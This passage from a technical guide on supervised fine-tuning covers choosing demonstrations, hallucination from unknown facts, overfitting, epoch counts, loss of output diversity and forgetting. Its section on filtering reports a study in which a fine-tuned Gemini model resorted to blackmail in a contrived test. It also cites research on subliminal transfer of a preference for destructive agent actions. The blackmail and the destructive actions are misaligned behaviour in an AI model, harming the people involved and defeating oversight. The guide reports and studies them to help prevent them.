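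Low perplexity can also mean that the model has little left to learn from an example. *TailSFT* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to examples the model already fits. Compared with standard SFT, the method almost always preserved or improved the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but it slightly lowered the score on a single attempt. This need not contradict GRAPE, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. A developer could choose the best-fitting answer to each prompt and still give less weight to prompts the model already handles well.

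### How many, and how varied

For three of their base models, Harada and colleagues compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found no consistent advantage for the larger sets. That agrees with LIMA's success with 1,000 demonstrations, but in their study LIMA's data brought smaller gains than equal samples from Alpaca and from UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations. LIMA's careful curation therefore brought no visible advantage on these benchmarks, most of which test ability rather than the style that people judged in the original LIMA study. A developer who wants to teach a skill should still expect to need more than 1,000 examples, since accuracy on maths problems kept rising with more worked solutions in Raghavendra's experiments.

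Adding examples helps less when they repeat each other. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) reports substantial redundancy in instruction datasets. Han and Huang measured how much each example helps the base model with related tasks when it appears in the prompt as a worked example. Selecting data by this measure did better than earlier selection methods on a limited budget. Difficult examples tended to help less with related tasks, so choosing the hardest examples is a poor way to build a small dataset.

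Variety also affects how widely a behaviour spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a Qwen model on maths solutions that always put the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts or technical problems. It boxed only 10.3 per cent of those answers, apparently because it had learned the rule as one about maths. When each training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5 per cent, a result the researchers can't explain. Stating the rule can therefore partly replace variety, but demonstrations from one subject may not be enough for a developer who wants a behaviour everywhere.

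### Facts the model does not know

Suppose a demonstration names the university where an obscure chemist studied, and the base model has never seen this fact. The model can lower its loss by memorising the name, but it may also learn a more general habit of giving a specific name whether or not it has a basis for one. That habit would make it hallucinate (state falsehoods as facts).

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. They tested which short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as highly known if the most probable answer was always right,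 maybe known if it was sometimes right, weakly known if only the samples were ever right, and unknown if no answer was ever right. About 36 per cent of the facts were unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size from each category and tested it on other questions. They reported results from when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten epochs, and from 50 epochs, when the model had memorised the training data.

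| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

A model that had learned the unknown facts missed nearly half the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. In datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm if training stopped early. Facts that the model only sometimes got right made the best training data. Highly known facts alone were less useful, which is another reason not to choose the demonstrations with the lowest possible perplexity.

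Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the dataset were unknown, the model trained on the original answers reached 43.0 per cent accuracy at its peak and 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. With the replacements, 61.8 per cent of the answers the model gave were correct at both points, but it answered only 59 per cent of the questions at the peak and 56 per cent after 50 epochs.

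Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main example, a small Qwen model reached 93 per cent accuracy on known facts outside the training set, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts in the set. There was no comparable drop when they left out the unknown facts. To find out why, they fine-tuned models on invented facts about places with either realistic names or random codes for names. The facts with realistic names caused forgetting that grew quickly with the number of facts, whereas even a million facts with codes caused almost none. If the models were simply learning to guess, both kinds should have done the same harm. They conclude that new facts mainly damage the model's memory of similar things.

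Guessing may still explain errors about things the model never knew, which their test doesn't measure. But the result suggests that new facts do the most damage when they resemble facts the model needs to keep. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. When every training example of one type of fact was unknown, the model's accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of that type made the drop considerably smaller, as did adding a few known facts late in training.

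Ordinary demonstrations are longer and mix facts with advice and opinion. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore split 3,468 crowd-written answers into single claims and tested whether a four-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall the factual ones. They asked five questions about each one and sampled two replies to each question. By this measure, the model could recall 79 per cent of the claims. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims that the Qwen model could not recall, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

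When the fine-tuned model was asked for 500 short biographies, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 36 per cent with the original data to 56 per cent with the rewritten data. But it refused 252 of the requests, up from four, and the total number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were about people whose biographies the ordinary SFT model had got wrong. This is an improvement if the assistant should admit ignorance, but a developer who values coverage may disagree. Replacing the crowd's answers to factual prompts with the model's own unchecked answers did not help, with 34 per cent of claims correct, because those answers already contained hallucinations.

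### Why removing bad examples often fails

Checking answers and discarding the bad ones has had mixed results, even when the only check is whether the attempt succeeded. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines demonstrations for agents in which a teacher takes over partway through a task. Discarding the teacher's failed attempts did not reliably help. Cutting off the late steps of long attempts raised accuracy slightly, by 0.3 points on one task and 1.4 on another, perhaps because the teacher was often struggling in long attempts.

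Filtering by behaviour is harder still, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in an informal study in June 2026. They traced three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

- It expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- It doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- It sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test where it has the opportunity.

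To find the source of these traits, the team compared Gemini's training with that of OLMo 3, which doesn't show them after SFT. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the team used OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models. When the answers came from two further Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each student's scores also roughly followed its teacher's. The prompts were the same throughout, so the answers must have made the difference.

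The team then replaced Gemini's answers with OLMo's on only the 734 of 10,000 prompts that had an answer mentioning a date. This removed the date confusion, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when the team did this for the 540 prompts where one of the models played a role. Replacement probably works better because it shows the model what to do instead, whereas after a deletion the model generalizes from Gemini's other answers.

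OLMo's low blackmail score after SFT may reflect a lack of ability, because the model hardly ever recognised the opportunity for blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, whichever teacher wrote the answers. For that trait, the prompts or the pretrained model seem to matter more than the teacher.

### Competing explanations and subliminal learning

A trait could survive filtering for several reasons. The filter may miss mild examples, and the model may generalise from these to stronger ones. The model may infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them, and adopt the rest of that character. The prompts may not make clear which behaviour is right, or may push the model towards the wrong one. The trait may also already be fixed in pretraining. For date confusion and blackmail, the swap of answers makes the prompt and pretraining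 explanations unlikely.

A model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now says "cat" more often. Filtering the data for mentions of cats could not prevent this, because the data contains only numbers.

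The effect is fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system message. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system message from training and in 13 per cent without one, compared with 9 per cent before training.

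Yet demonstrations can pass on more than a preference for certain animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary Alpaca prompts. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model improved from 27 to 44 per cent at counting letters, but a student with a different base model did not improve. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an extra filter for destructive actions removed only one of 1,200 demonstrations and did not reduce the transfer of a preference for such actions, though results varied widely between training runs.

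Google DeepMind counted its own results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began pretraining from different random weights, and earlier work suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) weakened this argument in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, and even when they trained all the weights, but it was usually much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any control, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among them. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19 per cent of students did,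 with a median rise of 0.8 points. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences did not transfer through number lists between seven-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Google DeepMind's own data provide better evidence that date confusion spreads by ordinary generalisation from related examples. Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts about dates were enough to produce it alone, but when the team mixed in Gemini's answers at random, it grew only gradually with their share. If the trait spread through hidden traces in everything Gemini writes, the subject of the answers shouldn't matter so much. The evidence on blackmail is less clear, because Gemini's answers to almost any group of prompts increased it, including 89 about harmful requests that one of the models refused. The team thinks Gemini passes on a general tendency to play roles.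 It doubts that the student adopts a complete Gemini character, since the three traits responded differently to the same changes, but it couldn't distinguish milder forms of this idea from generalisation.

### A choice between two datasets

Suppose a developer has an eight-billion-parameter base model and two sets of answers to the same 5,000 prompts. A very strong model from another company wrote set A, and a larger model from the base model's own family wrote set B. The developer measures the following (invented) figures:

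| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token for the base model | 1.10 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Perplexity | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong answers | 4% | 10% |
| Factual claims the base model can't recall | 30% | 12% |
| Tests in which the teacher gives in to a user who insists on a falsehood | 2% | 20% |

Set B is the better starting point because it fits better and contains fewer unfamiliar facts, although set A has fewer errors. The developer can easily fix B's 500 wrong answers by using A's answers wherever those are right. Deleting the prompts in which a user disputes a correct answer might not remove the teacher's tendency to give in, so the developer should use A's answers there too. If there are 300 such prompts, at most 800 of the 5,000 answers come from A, and perplexity rises only to about 2.1 if the answers are of similar length.

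The developer should still train one copy of the model on 1,000 examples from A and another on 1,000 from the combined set, then compare them on new prompts that test ability, factual accuracy and resistance to pressure. If the copy trained on A does better, the developer shouldn't reject it because of its higher perplexity.

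## How long to train, and how overfitting shows

After choosing the demonstrations, a developer has to decide how many epochs to train for. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists recent choices that range from two epochs on more than two million examples, for Olmo 3, to 15 epochs on LIMO, a curated reasoning dataset. The model may not learn the behaviour if it trains for too few epochs, and with too many it may overfit, which means it fits the particular training answers and does worse on new prompts.

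### Signs of overfitting

The usual test is to keep some demonstrations out of training and compute the SFT loss on them after each epoch. This held-out loss, or validation loss, normally falls at first and then rises, while the training loss keeps falling. *FictionalQA* (2025) found this U-shaped curve in models fine-tuned on invented documents.

An overfitted model may also reproduce training answers word for word. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a widely used test. The model receives the first k tokens of a training example and generates the most probable token at each step. The memorisation rate is the percentage of examples for which the output contains the rest of the example exactly. Some endings are easy to guess, so the developer should run the same test on held-out text. In the *FictionalQA* experiments,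 the models almost never completed held-out documents correctly, so correct completions of training documents had to come from memory.

This test can miss some memorised text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated sampling can recover examples that the most probable output doesn't contain. It also reports that repetition in the training data is one of the strongest influences on whether a model regenerates a text. Every epoch repeats the whole dataset, so a developer whose demonstrations contain private information has a reason to use few epochs, even if the answers are still improving.

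Long training can also make a model overconfident. Once it ranks the demonstrator's token first at nearly every position, it can lower the training loss further only by raising those tokens' probabilities towards 1. It may then become equally confident on new prompts where it is often wrong. To measure this, researchers group answers by the model's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If the model has 90 per cent confidence in 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

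*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change sharply from one epoch to the next. In a ten-epoch experiment, a measure of how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell by up to 0.29 in a single epoch. Developers should therefore measure calibration on the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) they release. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the demonstrated token slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other tokens, can improve calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), it reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

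The remaining sign is less varied output, which a developer can measure by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing them.

### Why held-out loss can rise while answers improve

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, although the held-out loss began to rise after the first. The additional epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores from a reward model trained to predict the contractors' rankings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward model score on held-out data.

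Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with LIMA. Its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did the quality of its answers, which ChatGPT rated on a six-point scale. They chose checkpoints by hand, using 50 held-out examples. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs on about 4,000 examples. Held-out loss was lowest after epoch 2, but the model's win rate on held-out prompts was highest after epoch 11.

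The two measures can disagree because the held-out loss compares the model with a single reference answer, while a prompt may have several good ones.

| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Good answer 3 (reference) | Bad answer | Share good | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.61 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% | 3.00 |

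The later checkpoint gives a good answer far more often, yet its loss is almost twice as high. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because even if each good answer were the reference a third of the time, the average loss would rise from 1.61 to 2.05. The higher loss reflects a real change, since the model now strongly favors one good answer, but this doesn't harm a user who needs only one.

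A few surprising words can also dominate the held-out loss, just as they can dominate perplexity. The loss is computed with teacher forcing, so it doesn't test how well the model continues its own text.

In an extreme case reported in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), training for 20 epochs at a low learning rate raised perplexity on the test answers to 16, while accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. The paper still treats this as a fault and recommends monitoring both measures. A rising held-out loss is a good reason to check the model's confidence and the variety of its answers, but it doesn't show that the answers have become worse.

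### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether it is better to train once on many examples or many times on a few. They fine-tuned three base models on long reasoning demonstrations that other models had written. They updated the weights after every example, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of epochs. They compared runs with the same number of updates. Each run started again from the base model.

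The table shows runs with 51,200 updates. The first number is the average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. The number in brackets is the training-token accuracy, which is the percentage of answer tokens that the model ranks first in a sample of 200 training examples.

| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
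| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Test accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model's top prediction was correct for nearly every training token, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose using training-token accuracy to decide when to stop. Training past that point made little difference to Olmo, but the smallest model lost more than half of its best score. Olmo's held-out loss rose substantially with more epochs and would have been a poor guide to when to stop.

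The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the comparison didn't favour repetition. They couldn't fully explain why repetition helped, but part of the reason was that the models learned to finish their answers. An answer cut off at the length limit has no final result to score. The models finished only 24 per cent of their answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, but about 89 per cent after 32. Demonstrations with wrong final answers also worked about as well as correct ones, much as the false sums did in Misra's experiments. Both findings suggest that the models were mainly learning how to carry out a long piece of reasoning and bring it to an end.

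A small dataset is not better in itself. In another experiment, Olmo trained for 16 epochs on maths solutions from an eight-billion-parameter teacher and averaged 26.1 per cent with 400 examples and 35.5 per cent with 1,600. With a much weaker teacher, the extra examples brought almost no improvement. A developer with good demonstrations and enough computing power should use more examples as well as several epochs.

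Repetition can also do harm when the training data is general instruction data. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 215,000 such examples. Going from two epochs to six raised its score on IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered its scores on all seven other benchmarks, including the maths test MATH, where it fell from 37.3 to 30.0. The extra epochs tripled the number of updates, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues kept it constant. The best stopping point therefore depends on how much the developer values the new behaviour compared with earlier abilities.

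### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

A model can do well on new prompts of the kind it trained on and still fail when the instructions change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argued that this is a general weakness of SFT. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

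In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The researchers also changed the visual input, by switching from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

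| Change between training and test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Cards of the other colour (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse in every case, and RL made it better, though only by a few points with the new card values. RL without any initial SFT failed completely, because the base model's rambling answers were impossible to score. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

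Later experiments trace much of the gap to the original SFT setup. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt replaced these names with numbers, a Qwen model's success rate was zero. With the same test prompt but a scoring program that accepted only the old words, its success rate was 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it did not follow the instructions about names, which had never varied in training. After SFT with randomly chosen names for the moves, it solved 89 per cent of the puzzles with numbered moves.

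Varied prompts weren't enough in the card game. With the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13, the Qwen model solved 6 per cent of games after ordinary SFT and 7 per cent after SFT with varied card values. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations raised the success rate to 86 per cent, or 89 per cent when the card values were also varied, compared with 80 per cent for RL. However, a model already trained with RL on the same game wrote the reasoning, so these SFT results depended partly on RL.

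Longer SFT can also make a model less accurate on tasks that differ from its training data. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested checkpoints throughout SFT. In the card game, accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, even though loss and accuracy on held-out games under the old rule kept improving. RL recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded the early peak. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a Qwen model on general reasoning data. The model's average score on six benchmarks outside the training subject fell from 55.3 at the best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.6.

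A developer can find the early peak only with a test that differs from the training data. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also reports an early peak, in one case a fifth of the way through SFT. As accuracy on examples with the changed rule fell, the loss on them rose. Held-out loss may therefore give a useful warning when the held-out examples differ from the training data in the way real requests will.

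Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that SFT generalises less well than RL because it is usually given less data. In their experiments on maths problems, RL learned from eight sampled answers per prompt, while SFT in the usual comparison got one and scored lower than RL on 12 kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. SFT nearly caught up when they gave it as many correct answers as RL had sampled, about 39,000, and did as well as RL when they also added 98,000 incorrect answers to match RL's total. It did slightly better still when 90 per cent of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger one.

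Some of the original gap probably came from formatting. After SFT on the larger model's answers, a Qwen model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing among ten options would give about 10 per cent. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find the model's choice. The best data again came mostly from a model that had already gone through RL, so these results don't make RL unnecessary. But they show that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises well, given varied data and a suitable stopping point.

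### How training narrows the output

SFT on one answer per prompt pushes the model towards that answer alone, but early in training the model can't yet fit each prompt separately. If demonstrators open 70 per cent of similar answers one way and 30 per cent another, its best prediction is a 70–30 split, which preserves the variety. After many epochs, it may have memorised which opening belongs to which prompt and be nearly certain of a single opening each time, even on new prompts. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity it found across several models to SFT neglecting rare patterns in the data and to the model forgetting some of what it knew before.

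In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity Olmo 3 lost at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. A second round of SFT, on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, reduced the loss to 38 per cent. Versions trained with RL directly from the base model lost 7 per cent on average.

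Counting different words would have missed the problem. In story writing, the reasoning model used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were far more alike in meaning. A judge model still rated its stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Some loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers can differ in many ways and a model that gives fewer of them will vary less. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. The drop was still 83 per cent as large on IFEval, but only 38 per cent as large on a set of programming problems.

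SFT doesn't always narrow the output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the people whose answers they were meant to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)², summed over all answers y.

In the example above, a population that gives the three good answers equally often has a collision probability of 0.33. The earlier checkpoint's is 0.28, so it is slightly too varied, and the later checkpoint's is 0.73, so it is much too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability between the target and the model is at most the square root of KL(target, model). SFT on enough data lowers this divergence, so it should bring the model's variety closer to the target's.

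They tested this with four small models on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. After fine-tuning on enough data, all four came close to the respondents' level. On programming problems, some models started out too varied and others too narrow, and SFT moved both towards the human level. The surveys contain many people's answers to each question, whereas Olmo's reasoning data came from only two models, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

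Where variety matters, a developer can include several good answers per prompt, ideally from different sources, or change the loss. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GEM, a method that rewards the model for keeping its output varied. When Llama 3.1 8B could make several attempts, GEM improved its results by five points in chat and eight in programming, and often matched ordinary SFT with half as many attempts.

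### Checks at each checkpoint

The developer should save a checkpoint after every epoch, or more often during the first one, and run the same tests on each.

| Check | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers to new prompts, from a judge and from tasks with known answers | Still improving | Continue, even if held-out loss is rising |
| | Falling | Return to the best earlier checkpoint |
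| Training-token accuracy | Close to 100% | Stop, and add new examples if quality is still too low |
| Share of answers that end properly | Low | Train longer, and check that the loss includes the end marker |
| Instructions with changed names, rules or formats | Falling while ordinary tests improve | Use an earlier checkpoint, or vary the prompts and include reasoning |
| Exact completion of training answers | Well above the rate for held-out answers | Remove private and duplicate text, then retrain from the base model with fewer epochs |
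| Confidence compared with accuracy | Too confident | Try label smoothing or an earlier checkpoint |
| Variety among correct answers | Falling where users need alternatives | Add answers from other sources, or use an earlier checkpoint |

Judging quality need not take much work. *Instruct-SkillMix* generated answers to 100 held-out prompts after each of 15 epochs and compared win rates, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. With 100 prompts, however, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. Choosing the best of 15 checkpoints also favours lucky results, so the developer should confirm the choice on prompts that weren't used to make it.

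If every checkpoint has the same fault, the number of epochs may not be the cause. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that runs with different learning rates and batch sizes could learn a new task equally well but differ greatly in how much they forgot.

When RL will follow SFT, the checkpoint with the best answers isn't necessarily the best place to start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four SFT checkpoints. RL generalised poorly from the checkpoint at 1,000 steps, much better from 2,000, and best from about 3,000, when the SFT loss had fallen to 0.05. Jin and colleagues also found that RL worked well only from a limited range of checkpoints. In their card game, the model at these checkpoints already solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of ordinary games, so RL had both successes and failures to learn from. A short trial of RL from two or three checkpoints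 in that range is a better guide to where to start than the SFT scores alone.

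## Measuring drift from the base model and the loss of earlier abilities

A model that learns a new task from demonstrations can get worse at things the demonstrations don't cover. Chen and colleagues note that early work on assistants, including the InstructGPT paper, called this loss the "alignment tax". The general term in machine learning is catastrophic forgetting.

A developer can measure the effect of fine-tuning by the change in the weights, the change in the answers or the loss of abilities. The weights can change without changing the answers, and the answers can change without any loss of ability, though people often treat the three as the same thing. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves the network's answers exactly the same. A model that now writes "four" where it used to write "4" has drifted from the base model, but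 it can still add. A model can also fail a benchmark without losing the ability it tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models specialised in code that answer a question about US presidents and then continue by writing code, which makes the answer hard for a scoring program to find.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

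The formula for KL divergence sums over every possible answer, which is impossible for a real model. But KL(p, q) is also the average of ln p(y) − ln q(y) over answers drawn from p, so a developer can estimate it:

1. Sample answers to a set of prompts from the model named first.
2. Have both models compute the log-probability of each answer, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Subtract the second model's figure from the first's, and average over the answers.

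Take the base model from the earlier example with four answers, and suppose fine-tuning has changed its probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Base model | Fine-tuned model | ln (base / fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 |

The exact KL(base, new) is 0.77 nats. If the four answers appear five, three, one and one times in ten samples from the base model, the estimate is 0.67. If the third answer appears twice and the fourth doesn't appear, it is 0.87. Estimates from small samples are therefore noisy, especially when rare answers have large terms.

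The direction of the KL divergence affects which changes the estimate can detect. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the fine-tuned model gives it half the time, while the relative frequencies of the other answers stay the same. KL(new, base) is 3.9 nats, but KL(base, new) is only 0.69, because samples from the base model almost never contain the harmful answer. Sampling from the new model is therefore the better way to check for new behaviour.

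The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. But a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to list, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only prompts from the new task.

### Measuring forgetting with benchmarks

To measure lost abilities, researchers score the model before and after fine-tuning on benchmarks that the demonstrations don't target. Chen and colleagues use the average drop,

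drop = (1/M) Σ (accuracy before − accuracy after), summed over M benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, instruction following and programming. Chen and colleagues also included two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour.

An average can hide a good deal of forgetting, since newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the results question by question. They count the questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtract the number they would expect from guessing. If a test has k options per question and the model's accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, the expected share is

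chance forgetting = [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b).

The first factor estimates how many answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so if 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, another 6.7 per cent were probably lucky guesses.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 such questions falls from 80 to 70 per cent, because 150 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Chance accounts for about 20 of the 150, which leaves 130. About 733 of the original 800 correct answers were not lucky guesses, so the model has lost roughly 18 per cent of them, although its score fell by only ten percentage points. The correction assumes that the model guesses at random and independently each time. Scoring the base model twice is also sensible, because it shows how many answers change without any training.

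Harmon and colleagues used this method to compare nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after common kinds of post-training, on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clearly improved maths performance. They found much less forgetting than earlier experiments on continual learning had suggested. Their results are a useful check on the laboratory studies below, which mostly train a small model on one narrow task.

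A model may be most likely to lose the abilities it acquired last. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) studies models that were trained further on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages after post-training. The figures here are for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

| Benchmark | Pretrained model | After post-training | After training on the passages |
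|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard maths problems | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |

The models lost most on the benchmarks where post-training had helped most. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 across the four models in the study. One model, Qwen3 8B, had become worse at mixed reasoning during post-training, and training on the new passages raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the pretrained model's 56.5. Further training thus seems to move a model back towards its pretrained state. The study trained on passages rather than demonstrations, so SFT on well-chosen conversations may do less harm to instruction following.

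### RL's Razor

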